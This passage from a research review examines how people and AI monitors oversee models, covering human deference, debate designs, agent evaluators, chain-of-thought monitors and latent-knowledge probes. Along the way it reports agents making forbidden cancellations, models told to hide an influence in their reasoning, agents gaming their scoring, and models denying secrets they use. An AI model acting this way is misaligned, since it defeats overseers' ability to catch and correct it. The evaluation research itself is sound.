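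*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the others.

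A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole MMLU result. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 57% alone. If they copy the chatbot on the questions they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or 75.5%. This assumes that the chatbot does as well on questions people don't know as on the ones they do, which is probably generous. The transcripts also don't prove that people used the strategy, because long conversations may just mean that the questions were hard.

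The strategy can't explain the QuALITY result, because people had no prior knowledge of the stories. The number of messages on QuALITY had no clear relation to accuracy. Participants said they asked the chatbot for quotations and looked for them in the text, which is a real form of checking.

Once the model knows everything the reviewer knows, a reviewer who copies the model's answers on unfamiliar questions gets the same score as the model.

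### Research that made people more confident in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects few people know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Every question had two possible answers.

In the preliminary study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model got exactly three of the four right when asked directly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate.

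| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People with the model | 69% |
| People with the model and arguments for both answers | 73% |

The first group did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003). The second group's shortfall could have been chance (p = 0.37).

In a longer version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that people were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Afterwards, people across both groups were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. But their overall accuracy of 71% means they were wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

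In 20 of those 72 successes, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deception.

The main study gave people more time and outside sources. The 106 freelancers who took part each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer written by GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

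People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%.

Participants rated the probability of each answer before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it and after their research. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose during the research even when that answer was wrong. A $15 bonus per correct answer, offered to the later participants, didn't remove this effect. The written comments suggest that confidence rose because people often took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. The list was also a weak tool, because experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

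Ten other people did the research with no AI help and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered anyone's score. But scores varied much less among people who saw those answers, as they would if most people were deferring to GPT-4, since anyone who always deferred would have scored exactly 75%.

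### Who chooses the side to argue

Researchers often test judges through *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The result depends heavily on how the model comes to argue for that answer:

| Design | What the judge sees | Score for always siding with the chosen or assigned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | One model arguing for an answer it was given, which is wrong half the time | 50% |
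| Open consultancy | One model arguing for the answer it prefers | The model's own accuracy |
| Debate | Two models arguing for opposite answers they were given | Not applicable |
| Open debate | Two models arguing, one of them for the answer it prefers | The model's own accuracy, if the judge knows which side it prefers |

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared these designs in 2024 on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing and four models of varying strength judging. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. Most judges did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better alone.

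In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong choices but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. The better design therefore depends on how often the model is right. On the questions with articles, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, and open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate.

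These open results show less about deference than they seem to. The researchers reused the assigned conversations in which the model happened to be arguing for the answer it preferred, rather than running new ones. The judges therefore couldn't know that the model preferred the answer it was defending, and had no reason to trust it more.

Later results are mixed. In the preliminary study by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate where the model was wrong (p < 0.001). This matches the 2024 pattern, although the comparison wasn't planned in advance. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, a weak judge did no better than guessing after debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

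### What a balanced test gains and loses

Assigning the wrong side half the time gives the tester many more errors to study. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 200 questions. A realistic test then contains 20 wrong answers, and if reviewers reject half of them, the standard error of that rejection rate is 11 points. A balanced test contains 100 wrong answers, which cuts the standard error to 5 points with the same rejection rate.

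But a balanced test also rewards suspicion. Suppose that reviewers are cautious with one tool and trusting with another:

| | Cautious | Trusting | Always accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy if half the answers are right | 75% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Accuracy if 90% are right | 79% | 89.5% | 90% |

The cautious tool scores 7.5 points higher than the other tool on the balanced test but 10.5 points lower on the realistic one. Neither tool does better than deferring to the model when the model is right 90% of the time.

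As with a monitor's precision, the tester can correct for the different mix only if the rates in the first two rows stay the same, and they probably wouldn't. People who know that a model is usually right have a reason to trust it before they read its argument, and a balanced test removes that reason. Recchia and colleagues kept the model's natural accuracy because they wanted to study this bias toward trusting the model.

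A model that chooses its own side makes mistakes mainly on hard questions, but a model told to argue for a wrong answer must sometimes defend it on easy questions, where a judge can spot the error. The 2024 researchers suggest this is why judges caught fewer wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. A model may also argue less convincingly for an answer it wouldn't have given.

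Adding reviewers produces more data without changing the mix of questions. In the main study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people judged the same 12 wrong answers, for a total of 1,272 judgements. These give a good estimate of how people react to those 12 mistakes but little information about how they would react to others, so adding questions would help more than adding reviewers.

Hiding the model's answer from the judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias, because the judge may guess what the model would say. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some tests should show judges the model's usual answer first, to see whether an oversight method still works on people who are inclined to believe that answer.

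### Scoring justified and unjustified switches

The scores for switching and holding firm, described earlier, can help distinguish people who check the AI's answers from people who defer to them. Schemmer and colleagues call these scores relative AI reliance (how often people switch to the AI's answer when they are wrong and the AI is right) and relative self-reliance (how often people keep their own answer when they are right and the AI is wrong).

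Suppose a reviewer answers 40 yes/no questions:

| First answer | AI's advice | Questions | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |

The reviewer's relative AI reliance is 9/12, or 75%, and their relative self-reliance is 1/4, or 25%. Their accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, which is still below the AI's 80%.

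A reviewer who leaves shared answers alone is more accurate than the AI only if their justified refusals to switch outnumber their unjustified ones. Here the reviewer makes one justified refusal and three unjustified ones. Because the AI is right in three times as many of the disagreements as the reviewer, a reviewer who misses a quarter of the justified switches would need a relative self-reliance above 75% to beat the AI. A tool that led to 11 justified switches and 2 justified refusals would bring the reviewer's accuracy to 33/40, or 82.5%.

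The two scores can't replace a comparison with the deference baseline, because neither depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI perform better together than either does alone.

Splitting results by whether the advice was right can change how an apparent improvement is interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference chance could easily explain. The researchers conclude that the gain does not show that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

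Asking reviewers to answer before they see the model's answer can affect the result. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people and AI systems did worse together when people saw the AI's answer before trying the problem. A test that makes everyone answer first may therefore overstate how well reviewers will do in a job where they see the model's answer from the start.

A reviewer can correctly reject an answer without finding the mistake in it. On a yes/no question, someone who distrusts a wrong answer for a bad reason still reaches the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of worked solutions on which experts marked or described the errors. Testers can use them to score a judge's verdict and its diagnosis separately. One part, on computer programs, contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify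 what is wrong with it, and the judge has to spot the bad reasoning.

### Comparing evaluators of AI agents

Judges of AI agents have to assess what an agent did as well as what it said. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied this with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a database. Im ran 2,160 episodes of airline and retail customer service and scored each one in four ways:

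- *Native scoring* compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- A *judge*, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript without an answer key.
- A *judge with policy* is the same model, which also reads the company's rules.
- A *boundary check* is a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one occurred.

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read an episode twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed. Passing every episode would have matched native scoring almost as often, 53.4% of the time.

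To find out who was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict, and then settled their differences. Im had drawn the episodes from each pattern of agreement and disagreement and weighted them to represent all 2,160. On whether the agent handled the request correctly, the estimates were:

| Evaluator | Matches human label | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
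|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Boundary check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| Pass everything | 56.8% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

Because every verdict is pass or fail, the counting identity from earlier applies. Native scoring has an error rate of 18.2% and the judge has one of 41.6%. They disagree on 43.8% of episodes, so both must be wrong on about 8%. Native scoring was therefore right in roughly three-quarters of the disagreements. In most of the shared errors, both wrongly passed the episode.

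The most serious failures were forbidden changes. In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode. The human labels confirmed 11 such cases in the sample, along with 55 episodes in which the agent did everything right. Im also tried stronger judges, this time with complete transcripts:

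| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

Reading the policy led the strongest judge to catch every forbidden change but also to reject most of the good work. A test containing only failures would have ranked this judge first.

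The boundary check was guaranteed a perfect score on forbidden changes, because Im counted a case as forbidden only if the agent made a change that the task didn't call for, and the check flags every such change. It also had part of the answer key, which the judges lacked. When the agent made an expected change but got the details wrong, the check didn't flag it. Of the 53 episodes that humans labeled as having a wrong decision about changing the database, the check caught 24 and native scoring caught 40.

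The human labels are less reliable on whether the agent followed company policy. The two annotators agreed on only 65% of episodes at first, and on 74% after meeting to clarify the criteria. Always answering "compliant" would have matched the final labels 68.8% of the time, and no evaluator did better. The exact figures may not carry over to other settings, because the study covers only two kinds of customer service and judges from one company. The main judge also came from the same model family as the agents, and judges tend to give higher ratings to models similar to themselves.

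Im also tested whether a second model could prevent forbidden changes by checking each change before it took effect. Without these checks, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones. The checks did not significantly reduce these rates. In two retail episodes that Im traced, the checking model rejected valid requests because it had received a shortened record that left out the order's status or the customer's login. The judge passed both episodes even though the customers didn't get what they had asked for.

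## Testing monitors and explanations

A monitor often has to check what a model does as well as what it answers. When a coding agent spends an hour changing files, the overseer usually hasn't done the same task and has no work of their own to compare, so there is no disagreement set in the original sense. Two other kinds of conflict can replace it. The monitor's verdict may contradict the model's own account, as when an agent reports that it tidied a folder and the monitor flags deleted data, or the verdict may contradict a reference label.

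A conflict between the monitor's judgment and the model's account is easy for anyone to spot, but it doesn't show which is right, and there is no conflict to spot if the monitor believes the account. *No One Monitor Fits All*, which compared five monitoring strategies across five models, found that an agent's reasoning can mislead judges on tasks where the agent may cheat its scoring. On average across the models, judges did best when they saw only two debaters' arguments and not the record of the agent's work.

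Reference labels are harder to get for actions than for answers. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, produced them in two ways. First, they made 500 changes to software projects so that the code departed from its documentation but still passed every existing test. They confirmed each change with a new test that the original code passes and the altered code fails. Second, they collected 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to an agent's decision, and gave the monitors only the record up to the objection. On scales from 0 to 1, none of the eight monitors scored above 0.73 on any measure for the altered code, or above 0.61 for the user objections.

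Labels based on complaints cover only the decisions that users noticed. If an agent makes a bad decision and the user accepts it, that shared error never enters the test. The altered code avoids this problem because the experimenters know what they changed, but the changes are artificial.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs that something improper influenced the answer. Two studies from 2026 tested such monitors on samples deliberately chosen to be unusual.

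In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven models tasks with an irrelevant influence added to the prompt. For example, a user comparing two email services mentions in passing that one company lobbies against open-source projects. In the multiple-choice task, the influence was a set of worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position. The researchers kept only the cases where the model behaved differently with the influence than without it. The disagreement here is between two runs of the same model, and if they match, the monitor has nothing to detect.

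A monitor based on GPT-5, which was told exactly which influence to look for, then read the reasoning. In a second version of each task, the prompt instructed the model to act on the influence and hide doing so.

| Task | Caught, influence left implicit | Caught, model told to use and hide it | False alarms, implicit influence but no change | False alarms, no influence present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
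| Everyday choices | 16% | 62% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Ratings of essays, poems, job candidates and patients | 57% | 68% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 19% | 60% | 9% | 2% |
| Choosing a software library | 93% | 94% | 22% | 3% |

Models that were told to hide the influence often mentioned that instruction in their reasoning, which made them easier to catch. A well-meant instruction to focus on practical factors such as price instead lowered the catch rate on everyday choices from 16% to 5%, though the models switched answers almost as often.

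The catch rates apply only to changed behaviour, so they don't measure what share of a monitor's flags would be correct in ordinary use. That share also depends on the base rate and on false alarms. Duzan and Cooper Stickland measured false alarms separately, but in their cases with no influence, they falsely told the monitor that a particular influence was present. A deployed monitor wouldn't be told which influence to look for and would have to consider everything in the prompt.

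Some of the misses may not be real. For everyday choices, the researchers required a model to give the same answer in at least four of five runs without the added detail. A model that gives a different answer one time in five will sometimes switch by chance when the detail is added. If a monitor then correctly finds that the detail had no influence, its answer counts as a miss.

The researchers also checked the monitor against a human reader on 120 cases of changed behaviour. For each task and version, they drew five cases the monitor had caught and ten it had missed. The reader, who didn't know the monitor's verdicts, agreed with 88% of them.

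This sampling rule allows a closer look at the misses, but 88% is not the agreement rate for all changed behaviour. For implicit influences on the choice of software library, the reader confirmed three of the five catches and all ten misses, which is 87% agreement. But the monitor flagged 93% of all such cases, so the weighted figure is 0.93 × 60% + 0.07 × 100%, or about 63%. Five catches are too few for a reliable estimate, but the unweighted figure is clearly misleading. The sample also contains no unaffected answers, so it can't measure false alarms on them.

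The human reader found no sign of influence in 76 of the 80 cases that the monitor missed, even though the model's behaviour had changed in every case. A test that compared the monitor only with a human reader would have counted these 76 cases as successes. Exposing them as misses required a second run without the influence.

Adding more monitors barely helped. A case counted as caught if any of five different monitors flagged it. With implicit influences, the five together caught 27% of the changes on everyday choices and 21% on multiple-choice questions. The catch rate rose much more when a model had to trace a chain of several facts to act on the detail, from 12% to 51% on a subset of the everyday choices.

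### A test set rich in monitor errors

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-14B, an open model, to look for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models read the code, the model's reasoning, its answer and a reference answer, then rated each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. The researchers used 30 labelled cases to develop the jury's instructions and 59 others to test the jury. They deliberately overrepresented the monitor's errors.

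The jury matched the human label on 25 of the 59 test cases, or 42%. Rating every analysis correct would have matched 31, or 53%. The jury recognised only 4 of the 16 incorrect analyses. In one of the 12 it missed, DeepSeek claimed that null characters hidden in a piece of text could make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this, although all the functions involved stop reading at the same null character.

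The figure of 42% is not the jury's accuracy on ordinary analyses, because of how the researchers chose the cases. The comparison with the baseline is also doubtful, since selecting the jury's mistakes lowers its score without necessarily lowering the baseline. Suppose a jury rates 160 of 200 analyses correctly, and 53% of the analyses are correct. A tester who keeps all 40 mistakes and only 40 of the successes will measure the jury's accuracy as 50%. If 53% of the selected analyses are also correct, the jury will appear to do worse than the baseline, even though it is 80% accurate on all 200. Importance weights could fix this, but only if the tester knew each case's chance of selection.

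The jury also scored below the baseline on two other models' analyses of the same tasks (56% against 65%, and 55% against 62%). If the researchers selected the tasks by the jury's errors on DeepSeek-14B, these two results are better evidence of a real weakness than the DeepSeek-14B result, though the tasks may still be unusually hard.

The false-alarm rate has the same limitation. The jury marked down 17 of the 31 correct analyses (55%), but the set was chosen to contain many errors, so the rate on ordinary analyses could be much lower. The study is more useful for showing what kinds of mistake the jury makes. It most often rated incorrect analyses as partly correct. When the researchers required quoted evidence from the code, the jury became too strict and rated almost nothing correct.

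In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. A monitor with the answer key judged whether this opinion had changed the model's answer in 22 cases. It had in half of them, and the monitor classified all 22 correctly. But every changed answer was the professor's option and every unchanged answer was correct, so a rule that ignored the reasoning would also have scored 22 out of 22. To show that reading the reasoning helps, the test would need cases where that rule fails, such as ones where the model chooses the professor's option for reasons unrelated to the professor's opinion.

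### Predicting what a model will do

An explanation should help an overseer anticipate a model's behaviour. Researchers test this by asking a reader, who may be a person or another model, to predict the model's answer to a new question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two stages of the test as

prediction without explanation = P(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

prediction with explanation = P(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

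where P is the reader, *x* is the original question, *y* is the model's answer, *e* is the explanation and *x*′ is the new question.

For example, in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, for instance as 2 to 9.

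The proposed explanation is that the names "max" and "min" mislead Gemma. If so, renaming the inputs to "a" and "b" should remove the error, even though the arithmetic stays the same. After the renaming, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. A reader without the explanation could easily have expected the error to continue.

Cases like this are where an explanation can prove its value, because it can't improve a prediction that the reader would get right anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the improvement by the reader's original error rate:

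normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain has the same form as PGR, with a ceiling of 100%. If a reader predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 80 with them, the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%.

A correction rate based only on the 30 wrong predictions would ignore any right predictions that the explanations spoil. If the explanations corrected 15 of the 30 but spoiled 5 of the 70 right ones, the correction rate would still be 50%. It would also reward luck, because a reader who guessed on yes/no questions would correct about half of their wrong guesses on a second try, even if the explanation were blank, and would spoil about half of their right ones. The normalised gain accounts for both effects because its numerator counts all 100 predictions.

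Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models' explanations of their own answers on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether two patients who differ only in age have heart disease. Five models, four of them among the 18, acted as readers. For GPT-5.2, the readers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the largest possible rise. This measure, the normalised gain, ranged from 11% to 37%.

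Dividing the gain in accuracy by the error rate makes it fairer to compare readers of different ability. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points for Qwen3-32B, the weakest reader, and by 4.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest. But Gemini had fewer mistakes to correct, so the normalised gains are closer, at about 34% and 23%.

These averages include predictions that all five readers got wrong after seeing the explanation, between 5% and 15% of the total depending on the model. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Across all models, the normalised gain was 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

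Most of the benefit didn't depend on a model having special information about itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such information when they trained two small models to predict the effects of changes to a prompt. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own.

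In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found with yes/no questions that explanations can help people too. When language models were the readers, the weaker one gained about 30 points on average and the stronger one about 15. The readers could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from a greater willingness to answer.

Explanations drawn from a model's internals have done less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a model's transcript and asked whether a specific change to the prompt would alter a behaviour, then let it use one of three tools that read that model's activations. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions. Their output changed some answers, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that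 one had caused the other.

### Readers who solve the task themselves

A reader can predict a competent model's answer by working out the right answer, without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where the readers were language models with up to 15 billion parameters that predicted the output of text classifiers. On film reviews, the readers gave the correct label almost every time, with or without explanations.

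Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the explained model is wrong, because readers who solve the task correctly will then mispredict the model's answer. Half the cases in their own tests were errors, so a reader who always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. But readers who saw only a task description and the possible label names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have given the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of its errors, without seeing any explanation.

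The reader and the classifier shared many errors, so oversampling the classifier's mistakes helps, but it does not identify exactly the cases that the reader would predict wrongly. To find those, the tester has to record the reader's predictions without the explanation.

Hiding the label names, for instance by calling them "Class 0" and "Class 1", creates a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues wrote dummy explanations that revealed which name belonged to which class but nothing about how the classifier worked. These scored higher than every real method in the comparison. They recommend including such a dummy as a control whenever a test hides the labels.

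### What the model knows and what a human would believe

Someone who can predict a model's answers perfectly may still not know whether the model believes them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) as the problem of designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI that honestly reports its beliefs. Christiano and colleagues introduced the problem in 2021. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), they contrasted a *direct translator*, which reports what the model internally represents, with a *human simulator*, which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

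Suppose a model inspects bridges using vibration sensors, while the bridges' owner sees only photographs:

| Bridge | Owner's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sound and is sound | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Has a visible crack | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Looks sound but has a hidden crack | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |

If the model reads its sensors correctly, the translator and the simulator differ only where the owner is mistaken. Training on the owner's judgements then favours the simulator, because the owner marks the translator's warning about the hidden crack as an error. In the running example, a perfect simulator would match all 1,000 of the overseer's labels, while a model that honestly reported its own answers would match only 720.

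The developer could train only on bridges that the owner is sure to judge correctly. This would stop penalising the translator, but it would also remove every case that could distinguish the two. The useful cases are bridges with hidden cracks that an engineer has since found. Sandwiching can supply such cases as long as an expert can check them.

### Classifiers that behave identically

Sam Marks, one of Karvonen's co-authors, has proposed a simplified version of this problem, which he calls *discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers give the same answer to every available input, but only one reaches it in the intended way. The tester has to work out which will be more accurate on the full range of inputs.

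In the hard version, the tester has no inputs on which the classifiers differ, so no method of choosing test cases can help. In the relaxed version, the tester may look at inputs where the classifiers differ but not at the correct labels, and so can't tell which classifier is right. In both versions, the tester has to look at how the classifiers reach their answers.

Marks and co-authors tried this on a small language model, Pythia-70M:

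1. They trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did.
2. On balanced data, which they held back, the classifier's output matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%. It had mostly learned gender.
3. Using only the original data, they found the 67 internal features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. They obtained these features with sparse autoencoders, described earlier.
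4. They looked at the text that activated each feature and judged that 55 of the 67 concerned gender.
5. They switched those 55 off. Accuracy on profession rose to 89%, and retraining the final layer on the original data raised it to 93%.

The final figure matches that of a classifier trained directly on balanced data. The researchers diagnosed and corrected the fault without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

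This was an easy case, since anyone can recognise a feature that responds to female pronouns. It also involved one classifier rather than a pair, though Marks thinks having only one makes the problem harder. One objection is that the autoencoders learned their features from general web text, which includes plenty of male nurses. Marks replies that the original biographies would probably have been enough to interpret the features. He concedes that the biographies couldn't strictly rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but he considers such a feature far-fetched.

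Marks expects the method to fail on ELK. A model may have one feature for "true" and another for "true according to smart humans". On questions that people answer correctly, both features respond to the same text, so a tester can't tell them apart by looking at that text. Working out what each feature represents is then as hard as the original question about the model's behaviour.

He suggests that researchers learn to identify features by their role in the model's computation rather than by the text that activates them. He also suggests starting with problems where bad reasoning should stand out. For example, if a model is supposed to report whether a vault is secure but has learned to report what the cameras show, its answers should always depend on features about cameras.

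### Models built with a known split

To test methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), researchers need models whose answers differ from that knowledge, and correct labels for the cases where they differ. They can build such models deliberately. Those in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and otherwise answer correctly, so the experimenters know in advance which answers will be wrong.

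*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment and describes the main test. Researchers train a linear probe on the model's activations using only prompts without Bob, where the model's answers are correct, then apply it to prompts with Bob, where they are wrong. The original study showed that the probe could still recover the correct answer. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes in the middle layers often found knowledge that didn't depend on the model's final output. That review also describes models from 2025 that use a secret, such as a hidden word or the user's gender, while denying that they know it.

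The probe result is encouraging because the training data didn't determine what the probe would learn. The probe could have learned to predict the model's output, which fits the prompts without Bob equally well.

One objection is that a planted split can be much easier to detect than a natural one. If a model hides a secret word, a tool can flag any concept that is active as the reply begins but appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is why their three tools succeeded on planted behaviours but not on natural ones. When Gemma misreads the function, the cause is an ordinary word in the prompt, so there is no unrelated concept to flag. The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations, described earlier, support this argument.

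A successful probe also needs to be compared with a classifier that uses only the text. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether DeepSeek's security analysis contained a particular reasoning step. The probes worked well, but a simple classifier given only the words did about as well. The equivalent check on a quirky model is to test whether a classifier trained only on the wording of the questions can also recover the right answers.

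The most serious objection is that the probe could learn what people think instead of what is true. A quirky model's errors follow an artificial rule tied to one name, whereas human beliefs appear throughout a language model's training data and may be as easy for a probe to find as the truth. If people label the probe's training data correctly, both fit the labels perfectly. Experimenters could test this more closely by training a model to repeat a common human misconception on questions whose answers they know, then fitting the probe only to questions that people get right.
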